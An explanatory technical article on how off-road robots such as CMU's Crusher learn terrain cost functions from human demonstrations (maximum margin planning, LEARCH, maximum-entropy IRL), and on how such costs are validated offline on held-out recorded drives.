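# Validating learned cost functions in mobile robots: offline tests and finding the cause of a failure

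## The cost function between perception and planning

Many mobile robots that drive across open country choose a route by adding up costs. A cost function is a rule that turns a description of a patch of terrain, or of a manoeuvre, into one number, which is lower for what the robot should prefer. The planner, a search program, then looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers can write the rule by hand and adjust it until the robot drives well, or a program can learn it from demonstrations, which are routes that a person drives or draws to show how the robot should behave.

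Much of the early work on learned costs comes from Carnegie Mellon University. David Silver (not the DeepMind researcher of the same name), Drew Bagnell and Anthony Stentz applied the idea there to Crusher, an unmanned vehicle that could cross ditches, large boulders and dense vegetation. They could use demonstrations both to train the cost function and to test it, since engineers can keep some routes out of training and check whether the robot would have chosen them. How much such a test proves depends on how the rest of the robot uses the costs, and so does the harder task of finding the cause of a failure.

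### One decision on Crusher

*Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010) describes Crusher's task as driving itself between points 0.2 to 2 km apart in rough terrain. The robot's own sensors reached about 60 m. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) sets out the steps from sensor reading to wheel movement.

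Cameras and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. Perception software divides the ground around the vehicle into a grid and computes a list of features for each cell. These include the height of the tallest object, the density of material at wheel level and at hull level, and an estimate of whether the object is solid. The cost function converts each cell's list into one number, and the grid of these numbers is called a costmap. Crusher's software produced a detailed costmap out to 20 m and a coarser one out to 60 m, and updated both continuously.

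Beyond 60 m, the vehicle relied on satellite or aerial images and airborne LiDAR scans. A second cost function turned these into a costmap of the whole area in advance. The software then merged this costmap with the live one, so the planner had a cost for every cell between the vehicle and its goal.

Planning also had two levels. A global planner called Field D*, which suits costs that keep changing, searched the merged costmap for the lowest-cost path to the goal without accounting for the vehicle's turning circle. A local planner evaluated a small set of short manoeuvres that the vehicle could physically carry out, adding to each the global planner's path from the manoeuvre's endpoint to the goal. Crusher began the combination with the lowest total cost, and the whole cycle ran again on new data before Crusher had finished it.

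The arithmetic underneath is simple. If F_x stands for the features of cell x and C for the cost function, then a path P costs

$$C(P)=\sum_{x \in P} C(F_x)$$

and every cell's cost must be above zero. Planners add refinements of their own, though. Many charge a cell 1.4 times its cost (the square root of 2) when the path crosses it diagonally, because the diagonal is longer. Many also allow for the width of the vehicle by counting the costs of neighbouring cells, either as a weighted sum or by taking the worst of them. The same costmap can therefore produce different driving under different planners.

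Robots built this year still follow the same general plan. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) run a long-range planner on a costmap learned from satellite images, aerial LiDAR and public maps. This planner sends waypoints to a short-range planner, which uses its own costmap from the onboard sensors. On one test drive, their robot, a Clearpath Warthog, came to a heap of sand that was missing from the long-range map. The short-range planner stopped the vehicle, the software marked that spot as high-cost in the long-range map, and the long-range planner planned a route around it.

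### Why passable and impassable are not enough

The simplest cost function sorts ground into two kinds, passable and impassable. Early outdoor robots used this approach, and it works on open ground with clear obstacles. Silver and colleagues point out that in such places a wide range of cost functions leads to nearly the same path, since all of them send the robot around the obstacles and across the free space. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009) note in *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* that the cost function has to become more complex when the surroundings are less structured. Slopes, ditches, small rocks and vegetation of every height form a continuum. The Crusher robot could drive over most of this terrain, but some of it was much worse than the rest.

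A map that classes terrain only as passable or impassable can't express the ordinary view that bushes are worth avoiding up to a point. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a detour across 12 cells of grass, or by a shortcut across 6 cells of grass and 2 of bush. If the engineers class bush as impassable, the robot takes the detour, and would do so even if it were 100 cells long. If they class bush as passable, it costs the same as grass, so the shortcut costs 8 and the detour costs 12. The robot then pushes through bushes whenever that saves even one cell.

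A graded cost can. Let a cell of grass cost 1 and a cell of bush cost b. The detour then costs 12 and the shortcut 6 + 2b, so the detour is cheaper when

12 < 6 + 2b, which means b > 3.

An expert driver who takes the detour has therefore revealed that b is above 3, and nothing more. A value of 3.1 fits the demonstration and so does 300. Suppose that the expert's true value is 4. The shortcut then costs 14, and the same expert would accept a detour of 13 cells of grass but not one of 15. (Fixing grass at 1 loses nothing, because doubling every cost on the map leaves the cheapest path where it was.)

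Silver and colleagues reject setting b from a measured quantity, such as the probability that the vehicle gets stuck, as a general solution. A robot whose cost is the chance of failure can only maximise its own safety, so it cannot accept a slight risk to save a kilometre. It will also struggle to tell flat ground from slightly tilted ground, since it can cross both. If Crusher gets through bush and grass with equal certainty, then b equals 1 and the robot will drive through the bushes again.

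The objection also applies to more recent systems. *DGT-Map* (2026) learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each location and direction of travel, and for each of several vehicles, which is much more detailed than one number per cell. But that cost measures how much the terrain disturbs the vehicle. Someone still has to choose how many metres of detour are worth taking to avoid a given amount of shaking.

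That choice depends on the mission as much as on the terrain. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) trained the same program twice on one region of a map, once with an example path that kept to the road and once with a path that suited a vehicle trying to stay out of sight. On a separate region, the two learned costmaps led the planner along quite different routes, although the terrain was identical and only the teacher's preference had changed. For this reason, Silver's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (2010), uses the term "preference models", treating a cost function as a statement of which behaviours a person prefers over others.

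### Tuning by hand

People can drive well over rough ground but struggle to express their preferences as numbers. For most of the field's history, engineers have had to do so anyway. They write a formula with adjustable parameters that turns features into a cost, run the robot in the field or in simulation, watch what it does, change a parameter and run it again. Silver and colleagues call this one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics, and observe that researchers rarely publish any detail about a cost function beyond the fact that someone tuned it until the robot drove well.

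The procedure is quick with one parameter, such as b. But real terrain needs dozens of features per cell, and many of them have no obvious bearing on cost. Silver and colleagues ask, for example, whether a strong blue tint should make a patch more or less dangerous. The engineer is in effect solving an optimisation problem in dozens of dimensions by taking small steps from the current setting, and each step requires a test run. The engineer must also know the perception software and the planner in detail, and few people on a project do.

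A common way to reduce the engineer's work is to train a classifier that sorts cells into classes such as bush, rock and grass, so that the engineer only has to assign a cost to each class. This helps, but the classifier makes errors of its own, and a good classification score is weak evidence that the robot will drive well. Much of the training may go toward distinguishing two types of vegetation that make no difference to the vehicle, and even a rare confusion of soft vegetation with a rigid obstacle can ruin a drive.

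The tuning also never finishes. Engineers may have to retune the parameters whenever the robot misbehaves, and they must do so whenever someone adds or changes a feature in the perception software. A new site raises the same problem. Viswanath and colleagues built a hand-designed costmap to compare with their learned one, using a weighted sum of slope, ruggedness, step height, vegetation and map data. They set the weights for each site by trying every combination on a list. The best weights differed from site to site, and no single setting carried over.

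Silver and colleagues were most troubled that no theory explains why a hand-tuned setting works or predicts whether it will work on new terrain. Testing can show that a setting is good enough, but not how much better another might be. Engineers stop tuning when they run out of time or patience, and the setting they end up with may be far from the best.

### The blame problem

Silver and colleagues write that when a robot drives over something it should have avoided, or avoids something it could have driven over, it is unclear whether the fault lies in perception, planning, or the cost function that couples them.

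In the grass-and-bush example, any of three faults could make the robot take the same shortcut through the bushes where the expert would have taken the detour. Perception may have reported the two cells of bush as grass. Perception may have been right, but the cost function assigned bush a cost of 2, which lowers the shortcut's total to 10, below the detour's 12. Or both may have been right, and the costmap correctly gave the shortcut a total of 14 and the detour 12, but the planner missed the detour because the few manoeuvres it evaluated did not include the turn that begins it.

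Hand-tuning a cost function makes the cause of a failure even harder to find. If the engineers stopped because they ran out of patience, they cannot tell whether another week of tuning would have fixed the fault or whether no parameter setting could have. They can always try another adjustment, even if the cost function was not to blame.

The 2010 paper presents all this as a drawback of tuning by hand. It cites the experience of building Crusher, where hand-made costs had been "a large source of frustration", but does not report a set of failures that engineers traced to the wrong component. The doubt about whether more tuning would have helped is specific to hand-tuning, but the ambiguity between the three components arises in any robot that has them, however its engineers arrived at the costs.

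### Learning costs and learning actions

Cost functions are hard to write, and one alternative is to train a program to go straight from sensor data to steering commands. The program learns from many situations in which a person drove to predict what the person did in each. This approach, called action prediction, has been used in mobile robotics since the ALVINN system of 1989.

Silver and colleagues object that such a program only reacts. It does not predict what will follow from a left turn, so its current input must already contain everything that matters to the choice. This works for a robot that follows a marked path, but it is poorly suited to choosing between the detour and the shortcut, because that choice depends on how far the grass extends, where the goal lies and what is beyond the bushes. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a set of teaching notes, also criticises learning methods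 that ignore the planner, because they often produce short-sighted behaviour.

A robot that learns its costs still uses a planner, so it can still look ahead. This approach is called inverse optimal control. Optimal control starts from a known cost function and finds the best path, while the inverse problem starts from a path an expert has demonstrated and looks for a cost function that would make that path the best. Once the program has learned a cost of about 4 for bush, the planner can use it to plan a route to a new goal on a new map, without a demonstration of that route.

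The case against learned actions has weakened somewhat since 2010. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error on the total reward it collects over time, so later consequences shape what it learns, even if it runs no search while driving. *TADPO* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to off-road driving, but it too lists planning over longer distances among the common difficulties of such methods, which suggests that the old objection still partly holds.

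Keeping the planner also has a drawback. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) notes that learned costmaps usually ignore the controller, the software that steers the vehicle along the chosen path. A path with a low cost on the map can therefore be awkward for the controller to follow.

The other advantage of learned costs is that people can inspect them. An engineer can look at a costmap and check whether bushes have a higher cost than grass before the robot moves, whereas an action predictor outputs only commands. Viswanath and colleagues used the costmap to help explain why their robot drove further than a human operator over the same routes. They attributed most of the extra distance to errors in following the planned path, and a smaller part to the costmap, which was too cautious where grass gives way to brush. On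 one 195 m route the robot drove 220 m, and it sometimes went around lightly wooded ground that a person would have cut through.

An engineer who can see a wrong cost in a costmap can't always correct it. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (2025) distinguishes two designs. If a classifier labels the terrain, a user can directly raise the cost of bush at any time. Methods that learn their own internal description of the terrain handle unfamiliar ground better, but they typically don't offer this control. If such a method gives bush a cost of 2 when it should be 4, the engineer has no "bush" parameter to change.

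## Learning a cost function from demonstrated routes

Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, learns a cost function from the routes an expert drives. It requires that no other path between the same two points have a lower total cost than the expert's. Silver and colleagues based Crusher's learned cost functions on this method and its non-linear extension, LEARCH.

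### Maximum margin planning

The method starts from a cost function that multiplies each feature of a cell by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With F_x again for the features of cell x, and w for the list of weights, a path P costs

$$C(P)=\sum_{x\in P} w^{T}F_x = w^{T}\sum_{x\in P}F_x$$

The sum on the right is the path's feature count, which is the total of each feature along the path. In the grass-and-bush example, each cell has one feature that is 1 for grass and another that is 1 for bush. The detour has feature count (12, 0) and the shortcut has (6, 2).

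Let P_e be the expert's path. The cost function C must satisfy C(P) ≥ C(P_e) for every other path P between the same two points. But weights of zero satisfy this condition, because they give every path a cost of zero.

The remedy is to make the demonstration win by a margin, which should be small over a path that nearly coincides with it and large over a path that goes somewhere else. To get this, the method gives each cell a loss L_e(x), which is 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 everywhere else, and subtracts it from the cost of the alternatives:

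$$\sum_{x\in P}\left(w^{T}F_x-L_e(x)\right)\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in P_e}w^{T}F_x$$

The alternatives now look cheaper than they are, and the demonstration has to beat them anyway.

Silver and colleagues print the two cases of the loss in reverse, with 1 on the demonstrated path and 0 elsewhere. This is almost certainly a slip, because it would require the largest margin over the paths most like the demonstration, which contradicts their own explanation. In the 2006 paper, the loss is the number of cells that the planner visits and the teacher did not. *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, also sets the loss to 0 on the demonstrated path and 1 off it, although in their experiments the loss usually rises gradually with distance from the path, so that a near miss counts as almost correct.

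Requiring a margin isn't enough by itself. If the demonstrated route costs only slightly less than the alternatives, multiplying all the weights by a thousand makes the difference a thousand times larger. The method therefore minimizes the sum of the squared weights, subject to the constraints.

Suppose that a grass cell costs g, a bush cell costs b, and the routes being compared share no cells. An expert takes a 12-cell detour over grass instead of an 8-cell shortcut through 6 cells of grass and 2 of bush. This choice implies 12g ≤ 6g + 2b − 8, where the margin of 8 is the number of cells in the rejected shortcut. Elsewhere, the same expert drives through the same mix of grass and bush rather than take a 15-cell detour over grass, which implies 6g + 2b ≤ 15g − 15. Without the margins, the two choices imply only that bush costs between 3 and 4.5 times as much as grass. The smallest weights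 that satisfy both constraints with their margins are g = 7⅔ and b = 27, a ratio of about 3.5. The expert's true ratio was 4, so the method's estimate is in the right range but not exact.

Often no weights satisfy every constraint, because people don't drive perfectly. The method allows for this with a slack term, which measures how far a demonstration falls short of its constraint, and tries to keep the slack small. There is one constraint for every alternative path, far too many to list. But if the demonstration beats the alternative that is cheapest after the subtraction, it beats them all, and the planner can find that path by searching a costmap from which the loss has been subtracted. The problem becomes

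$$\min_w\;\; \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2+\left[\sum_{x\in P_e}w^{T}F_x-\min_{P}\sum_{x\in P}\left(w^{T}F_x-L_e(x)\right)\right]$$

where λ sets how strongly the method favours small weights, and the square bracket is the slack. It can't fall below zero, because the demonstration is itself one of the paths in the search.

The slack also limits how much the planned path can differ from the demonstrated one on the training routes. The path the planner picks from the ordinary costmap costs no more than the demonstration, so its loss is at most the slack. If training brings the slack down to 2, at most two cells of the planned path lie off the demonstrated one.

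To reduce the total, the program repeatedly plans a path P_* on the adjusted costmap and compares its feature count with that of the demonstration. Writing F(P) for the feature count of path P and η for the step size, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\left[F(P_*)-F(P_e)-2\lambda w\right]$$

The weight on bush goes up if the planned path contains more bush than the demonstration, and the weight on grass goes down if the planned path contains less grass.

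### The update on grass and bush

Both terrains start with a weight of 1, the step size is 0.05, and there is no margin or penalty on large weights. The planner first picks the shortcut. Subtracting the demonstrated route's feature counts from the shortcut's gives (6, 2) − (12, 0) = (−6, 2), so each step lowers the grass weight by 0.3 and raises the bush weight by 0.1.

| Steps taken | Grass | Bush | Cost of detour | Cost of shortcut | Cheaper path |
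|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | tie |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.2 | detour |

After two steps, the two paths have equal cost. Ratliff and colleagues note in *Learning to Search* that the method may follow any of the tied solutions, so the planner may return either path. If it returns the detour, the feature counts match and learning stops. If it returns the shortcut, one more step gives the detour the lower cost.

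The robot now reproduces the demonstration, but its learned cost for bush is 13 times its cost for grass. It would take a detour of 31 cells to avoid the two cells of bush, whereas the expert would drive through them rather than take a detour of 15. Much of this overshoot comes from the coarse step size. With a step size of 0.01, the robot first chooses the detour when the weights are 0.34 for grass and 1.22 for bush, a ratio of about 3.6. But the single demonstration fits both ratios equally well, so reproducing it is weak evidence that the learned costs are right.

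One more step in the same direction would have given grass a cost of −0.2, which planners such as A* can't use. The 2006 method therefore corrects the weights after any step that would leave a cell with a cost of zero or less.

Ratliff and colleagues also tried learning costs without using the planner during training. A trainer marked regions as having low, medium or high cost, and a regression program extended these labels to new terrain. The trainer knew the planner and had already seen the maps that maximum margin planning produced. The costmap looked right, but the planner's paths on it matched the teacher's much less closely than those from maximum margin planning did.

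### LEARCH

A weighted sum adds the same cost for each unit of a feature, whatever the values of the other features. It cannot represent, for instance, that dense material at wheel level should add a lot of cost when it is solid and very little when it is grass, unless an engineer supplies a feature for that combination. LEARCH ("learning to search") removes this restriction by adjusting the cost of all the feature values that describe a piece of terrain, taken together.

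It starts by giving every cell a cost of 1. In each round it plans a path for every demonstration, with the loss subtracted as before, and counts how often the planned and demonstrated paths visit cells with a given description F. The difference is

$$U(F)=\text{planned visits to }F-\text{demonstrated visits to }F$$

Where U is positive the cost should rise, and where it is negative the cost should fall. Changing the cost of only those exact descriptions would teach the robot nothing about ground that differs even slightly. LEARCH instead fits a regressor R, a simple function that predicts a number from the features. Its targets are +1 where the cost should rise and −1 where it should fall, and the size of U determines how much each target counts. The new cost function is then

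$$C_{\text{new}}(F)=C_{\text{old}}(F)\,e^{\eta R(F)}$$

In the first round of the grass-and-bush example, U is −6 for grass and +2 for bush. A regressor that can distinguish them returns −1 for grass and +1 for bush. With η = 0.2, each round multiplies the cost of grass by 0.82 and the cost of bush by 1.22. After three rounds they cost 0.55 and 1.82, a ratio of 3.3, and the detour has the lower total cost. Neither cost can reach zero after any number of rounds, so LEARCH needs no correction step.

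Multiplication also lets costs span a much wider range. Ratliff and colleagues tested this on a greyscale satellite image, using only blurred copies of the image as features. The best weighted sum produced a nearly uniform costmap, so the planner took the shortest path. With the exponential of a weighted sum, the planner followed the expert's preferences on new terrain after six rounds. They chose weak features to make the difference clear, but the exponential version also did better with a stronger set.

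LEARCH raises the cost of ground only where the planner's route goes and the expert's does not. It lowers costs along the expert's route only until the planner chooses that route, so a stretch of it may remain expensive. The planner can therefore reproduce an expert's decision to cross a bad patch for a shorter trip. Other methods of the time instead labeled whatever the expert drove over as good and the ground beside it as bad, even if the expert would have been happy to drive there too.

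The regressors can be small neural networks or decision trees, but each round adds another one to the final function, making it slower to compute, and Crusher had to compute costs continuously while driving. Linear regressors avoid this slowdown because a sum of linear functions is a single linear function. When linear rounds stop helping, LEARCH can fit one simple non-linear function and add its output as a feature. Later rounds then set its weight.

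### When the map changes during the drive

So far the features of each cell have been fixed, as they are on a satellite map. On a moving vehicle, the sensors record a bush first as a few distant laser returns and later as a dense cluster, and they record nothing behind a hill. Silver and colleagues handle this by cutting each demonstration into time steps. At every step, the program gives the planner only what the sensors had recorded up to then and compares the planned path with the rest of the expert's drive. It searches for one cost function that fits all the steps. About 3 km of driving gave Crusher hundreds of thousands of examples of places to cross and millions of examples of places to avoid. These examples are far from independent, because neighbouring steps cover almost the same ground.

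The update uses only cells that the sensors have observed. For other cells, the planner uses the costs it already has, such as those from the satellite map. Those costs still affect which path it chooses, so the learned function is also fitted to them.

The expert's plan causes more trouble. Suppose a driver heads straight on, sees a dead end ahead, and turns left. Just before the dead end came into view, the driver was presumably planning to go straight, but the log contains only the left turn. At that time step, the demonstration therefore seems to show a driver avoiding open ground for no reason. Recording the driver's intention at every instant would solve this, but Silver and colleagues consider it far too laborious.

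### Repairs for imperfect demonstrations

Some demonstrations are impossible to reproduce. Suppose an expert swings wide and crosses 14 cells of grass when 12 would have been enough. All the cells have the same features, so no positive cost for grass can give the longer path a lower total cost. LEARCH still counts two more grass cells in the demonstrated path than in the planned one, so it lowers the cost of grass, and it does the same in the next round. The cost of grass drifts towards zero, which undoes what LEARCH learned from other demonstrations.

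Balanced weighting stops the drift by dividing the planned visits by their total, and the demonstrated visits by theirs, before comparing them. Here the difference is 12/12 − 14/14 = 0, so the cost of grass does not change. Silver and colleagues prove that the balanced targets never oppose the original ones, so learning proceeds much as before where the two paths cross clearly different terrain. In their tests on overhead maps, balancing made little difference when a planner had generated the demonstrations, because those paths were optimal by construction. When people had drawn the demonstrations, balancing gave significantly better results on new routes.

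Smaller errors, such as driving slightly too close to a tree, need a different repair. They imply that trees have a low cost. Silver and colleagues let the program replace the demonstration with the lowest-cost path inside a corridor around it, and repeat this in every round as the costs change. In one illustration, two demonstrated routes ran a little too near some trees, which kept the learned cost of trees too low for the planner to match one of them. Replanning both routes inside a corridor smoothed them and roughly tripled the learned cost of trees, which was then high enough.

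Corridors make the problem non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution. Silver and colleagues report that this did not happen in practice once they used several demonstrations. A corridor that is too wide also smooths out details the expert meant to show. On logs from Crusher's own sensors, the choice of width changed the validation loss by less than 0.02, where the loss measures mismatch on routes kept out of training on a scale from 0 to 1. The replanning also leaves the path free outside sensor range, so a demonstration no longer conflicts with the robot's data when the expert knew about terrain the robot could not sense.

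Silver and colleagues use the slack to remove moments such as the one before the dead end. They train a cost function on a single drive, with more flexible regressors than they plan to use in the final version, and drop the time steps whose slack is a statistical outlier. They reason that if even an overly flexible function can't explain a step, the demonstration is probably at fault. When they removed about 10% of the steps from one drive, the fit to the other 90% improved, and the match on other routes improved slightly.

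One drive is weak evidence, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may have been right and the robot may lack the feature or manoeuvre that would explain the choice. They still recommend dropping such a step, because the robot could not have learned from it, but they suggest that an engineer check the removed steps for abilities the robot lacks. Without that check, the filter can discard evidence of a fault in perception or planning and make the fit look better.

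### The maximum-entropy model

Another way to handle imperfect drivers is to expect imperfection from the start. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that a person usually takes cheap paths and sometimes takes dearer ones. The probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost:

$$\Pr(P)=\frac{e^{-C(P)}}{\sum_{P'}e^{-C(P')}}$$

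where the sum runs over all paths P' between the same two points. Training looks for the costs that make the demonstrations most probable.

If grass costs 1 and bush costs 4, the detour costs 12 and the shortcut 14. With only these two paths available, the model predicts that the expert will take the detour 88% of the time. Doubling both costs raises that to 98%, so the lowest-cost path stays the same but the model describes a more consistent expert. A wasteful route by the expert would violate a constraint in maximum margin planning, but this model only assigns it a low probability.

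For a weighted sum of features, the update becomes

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\left[\mathbb{E}[F]-F(P_e)\right]$$

where 𝔼[F] is the average feature count over all paths, each weighted by its probability. The only change from the earlier update, apart from the margin and the penalty on large weights, is that this average replaces the feature count of one planned path. From weights of (1, 1), where the shortcut has a probability of 98%, a step of 0.05 leads to about (0.71, 1.10), almost exactly what the other method gave. The two part company later. Maximum margin planning stops once the detour wins by enough, while the maximum-entropy update keeps widening the gap, ever more slowly, because the detour's probability never quite reaches 1. More demonstrations, or a penalty on large weights, bring it to a halt.

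*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) replaced the weighted sum with a convolutional neural network, which computes each cell's cost from the pattern around it. The input was a 25 m square of laser data divided into 0.25 m cells. For each cell, it gave the average height, the height variation and whether the lasers had measured it. The program compared how often the demonstrated routes and the model's predicted routes visited each cell, and used the difference to adjust the network. For the training data, 13 people drove a converted golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes over a year, producing more than 25,000 overlapping trajectories of about 15 m.

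The best network's predicted routes were on average about 30% closer to the drivers' routes than those of the hand-made cost function then in use on the group's vehicles. Wulfmeier and colleagues also set a cost limit strict enough to reject all of a set of invented collision paths. At that limit, the network wrongly rejected 21% of the routes people had driven, compared with 44% for the hand-made function. Another of their three networks also predicted routes better than the hand-made function but rejected every driven route at that limit. Evidently, a network could predict routes accurately without its costs separating safe paths from collisions.

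The model's sum over all paths is difficult to compute. A program can calculate it exactly on a small grid, but in continuous space it must use a sample of paths, and the result depends on which paths the sample includes. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, point out that a path outside the sample may be more probable than the demonstration, so the robot may not reproduce the demonstration. They generate the comparison paths with the same solver that will later use the costs, and accept an update only if it brings the solver's path closer to the demonstrated one in features or in cost. This worked in simulation on a moving point and a robot arm, but the solver had also produced the demonstrations, so the tests did not include human error.

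*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) also compares each demonstration with paths from the planner itself. Morales and Ferreri wanted two powered wheelchairs to travel side by side so that their passengers could talk. Ten pairs of people drove for a total of 409 minutes in an office corridor. For each of 900 recorded instants, the planner generated its usual set of candidate trajectories, and Morales and Ferreri counted the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. Under the fitted weights, that choice had a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% under equal weights and 0.8% for a random pick. The probability under the fitted weights barely fell for pairs of drivers left out of the fitting.

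Morales and Ferreri changed several of the fitted weights before using them in the planner, because ranking candidates at single instants can't reveal faults that build up over a whole run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides. They also left collision avoidance to fixed rules that the costs cannot override. In simulation, the two vehicles kept a steady distance apart, whereas the human drivers had switched every few seconds between riding close together on a diagonal and riding wide apart side by side. No choice of weights could have reproduced both spacings, because the cost function had a single preferred distance.

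### One perception system and one planner

All these methods evaluate a cost function by the paths a particular planner finds with it. Silver and colleagues state that LEARCH chooses costs that reproduce the demonstrations with the perception and planning systems used in training, and they take care to make the training planner behave like the one on the vehicle. If the planner assigns a higher cost to crossing a cell diagonally, a diagonal visit has to count as 1.4 visits in the update. If the planner allows for the vehicle's width by averaging the costs of nearby cells, a visit to one cell counts as a partial visit to its neighbours.

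Crusher's two levels of planning made the match harder. The global planner could plan turns on the spot, so a modest cost on an obstacle was enough to route its path around it. The local planner had to begin a wide swerve immediately, and did so only if the obstacle's cost was high enough and the cost of the ground beside it low enough. Costs learned with the global planner are therefore generally too low for the local one. But training with the local planner added noise, because it evaluated only a few manoeuvres in each cycle and often none matched what the expert had done. Silver and colleagues reduced the noise by first learning costs for the global planner, then using them to pick the local manoeuvre that best suited the expert's drive, and treating that manoeuvre as the demonstration.

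The same dependence exists for perception. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that a cost function can even learn to compensate for a misaligned sensor. To avoid a related problem, Morales and Ferreri gave the training program the partner's recorded movements instead of the planner's forecast of them, so that the weights would not adjust to errors in the forecast.

Engineers have to learn the costs again whenever they change the perception software or the planner. After a perception change, they can do this by running the recorded sensor data through the new software, without asking anyone to drive again. A match with the expert's routes is evidence about the cost function only as used with the perception software and planner that produced the match.

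## Testing on held-out demonstrations

LEARCH adjusts a cost function until the planner reproduces the training routes, so the planner's success on those routes is weak evidence that it will plan well on new terrain. Engineers get better evidence from held-out demonstrations, which they don't use for training. They replay each recorded drive through the robot's own software and check whether the planner would have chosen the route the person drove. The test needs no vehicle and puts nobody at risk.

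### Replaying a recorded drive

Crusher's safety operators steered the vehicle by remote control through sets of waypoints while it logged raw camera and LiDAR data along with its route. Silver and colleagues recorded these drives over several months, in different places and weather, with three operators.

Engineers set some of the drives aside before training. To test on one, a program steps through the log as it does in training, giving the perception software only what the sensors had recorded up to each moment. The perception software computes the features of the cells observed so far, and the cost function turns these features into a costmap. The robot's actual planner then searches for a path from the vehicle's recorded position to the goal, and the program measures how far this path departs from the rest of the person's drive.

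The program then moves to the next time step, which starts from where the person drove, even if the plan led elsewhere. A bad plan therefore never takes the robot into a place the person avoided, which is one reason offline and real performance can differ.

Unlike in training, the costs stay fixed, and the planner should search the costmap without subtracting the margin. Silver and colleagues also kept held-out routes exactly as the person drew or drove them when measuring performance, even if they had smoothed the training routes inside a corridor.

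Raw sensor data lets engineers reuse the drives for testing, as it does for training. If they add a feature for the density of branches above the vehicle, the program can compute it for every recorded drive from the original images and laser returns. If the log contained only the old features, none of the old drives could test the new software. Engineers can then run the software on the same held-out drives before and after the change and look at the cases that got worse. Because the drives are identical, any difference comes from the software. If the engineers also relearn the costs with the new feature, they have to keep the same drives out of training again.

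Replay can't supply data that the vehicle never collected, so a new camera or a different mounting height calls for new drives.

Engineers can also test hand-tuned cost functions on the same drives, because the procedure doesn't depend on how the cost function was made. Crusher's engineers checked some of their hand-made changes on logged data. The test is simpler for satellite maps because the map doesn't change during a drive. A person draws a route on the map, and the planner computes one path between the same endpoints.

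### Validation loss and cost ratio

Validation loss measures how far apart the two paths lie. Let P_e be the person's path and P_* the planned one, this time on the ordinary costmap. For their tests of corridor width on overhead maps, Silver and colleagues used

$$L(P_*,P_e)=\frac{1}{|P_*|}\sum_{x\in P_*}\left[1-\exp\left(-\min_{y\in P_e}\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

where |P_*| is the number of cells in the planned path and σ sets how quickly distance counts as disagreement. (The printed formula seems to have lost the minus sign in the exponent, without which the loss would be negative.) A planned cell on the person's route adds nothing to the sum. A cell at a distance of half σ adds 0.22, one at σ adds 0.63, and one at twice σ adds 0.98. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the program averages it over all the held-out routes.

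Because this loss is an average, very different paths can have the same value. A planned path that stays 0.75σ from the person's path throughout has a loss of 0.43, and so does one that matches the person's path exactly for 57% of its length and is far from it for the rest.

The loss also does not measure the consequences of leaving the driver's track. Suppose a driver swerves around a rock on a 500 m route, and the planner goes straight over it, leaving the driver's track for 5 m. This adds at most 0.01 to the loss, although it could wreck the vehicle. If the planner instead passes a hill on the other side from the driver, and is far from the driver's track for 400 m, the loss is about 0.8, although the two routes may be equally good. Because the sum runs only over the planned path, a plan can also match the driver perfectly while skipping a dead end that the driver went into and came back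 out of.

The cost ratio compares the costs of the paths instead of their positions:

$$R=\frac{C(P_e)}{C(P_*)}$$

Both costs in the ratio come from the cost function under test. In the grass-and-bush example, the expert takes the detour of 12 grass cells. If the cost function gives bush a cost of 2, the planner takes the shortcut, which costs 10, and the ratio is 12/10 = 1.2. If bush costs 4, the planner also takes the detour, and the ratio is 1. A planner that always finds the lowest-cost path can't produce a ratio below 1, so a lower value suggests a fault in the planner.

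Silver and colleagues use a ratio because a difference would improve whenever all the costs shrank, even if the robot drove the same path. With bush at 2, the difference is 12 − 10 = 2. Dividing every cost by 100 reduces the difference to 0.02, but the ratio stays at 1.2 and the robot still drives through the bushes.

Adding a constant to every cell's cost can still bring the ratio of the expert's path cost to the planner's closer to 1 without changing the planner's behaviour. Suppose the expert's route crosses 12 cells that the cost function puts at 3 each, while the planner finds a route of 12 cells at 1 each. The ratio is 36/12 = 3. If every cell on the map costs 100 more, the ratio falls to 1,236/1,212, or about 1.02, and the planner still rejects the expert's route. If a cost function gives all terrain the same cost, the ratio only compares the lengths of the two paths, so it is 1 for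 paths of equal length even when the planner's route crosses boulders.

The cost ratio is therefore a poor way to compare two different cost functions, since each ratio is calculated using the cost function being tested. Silver and colleagues instead compared learned and engineered maps by validation loss. The ratio is more useful alongside the loss. For example, if the planner goes round the other side of the hill from the demonstrator and the ratio is 1.01, the cost function gave the two routes nearly equal costs.

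### The results on Crusher's data

Silver and colleagues first made up a cost function, applied it to an overhead map, and had a planner generate routes between random waypoints. They trained on increasing numbers of these routes and tested on a large separate set. The match kept improving, but by less each time, because later routes partly repeated what earlier ones had implied. When people drew both the training and the test routes, the cost ratio on the held-out routes also fell as the number of training routes grew. This is better evidence for the method, since the planner's routes were certain to fit some cost function.

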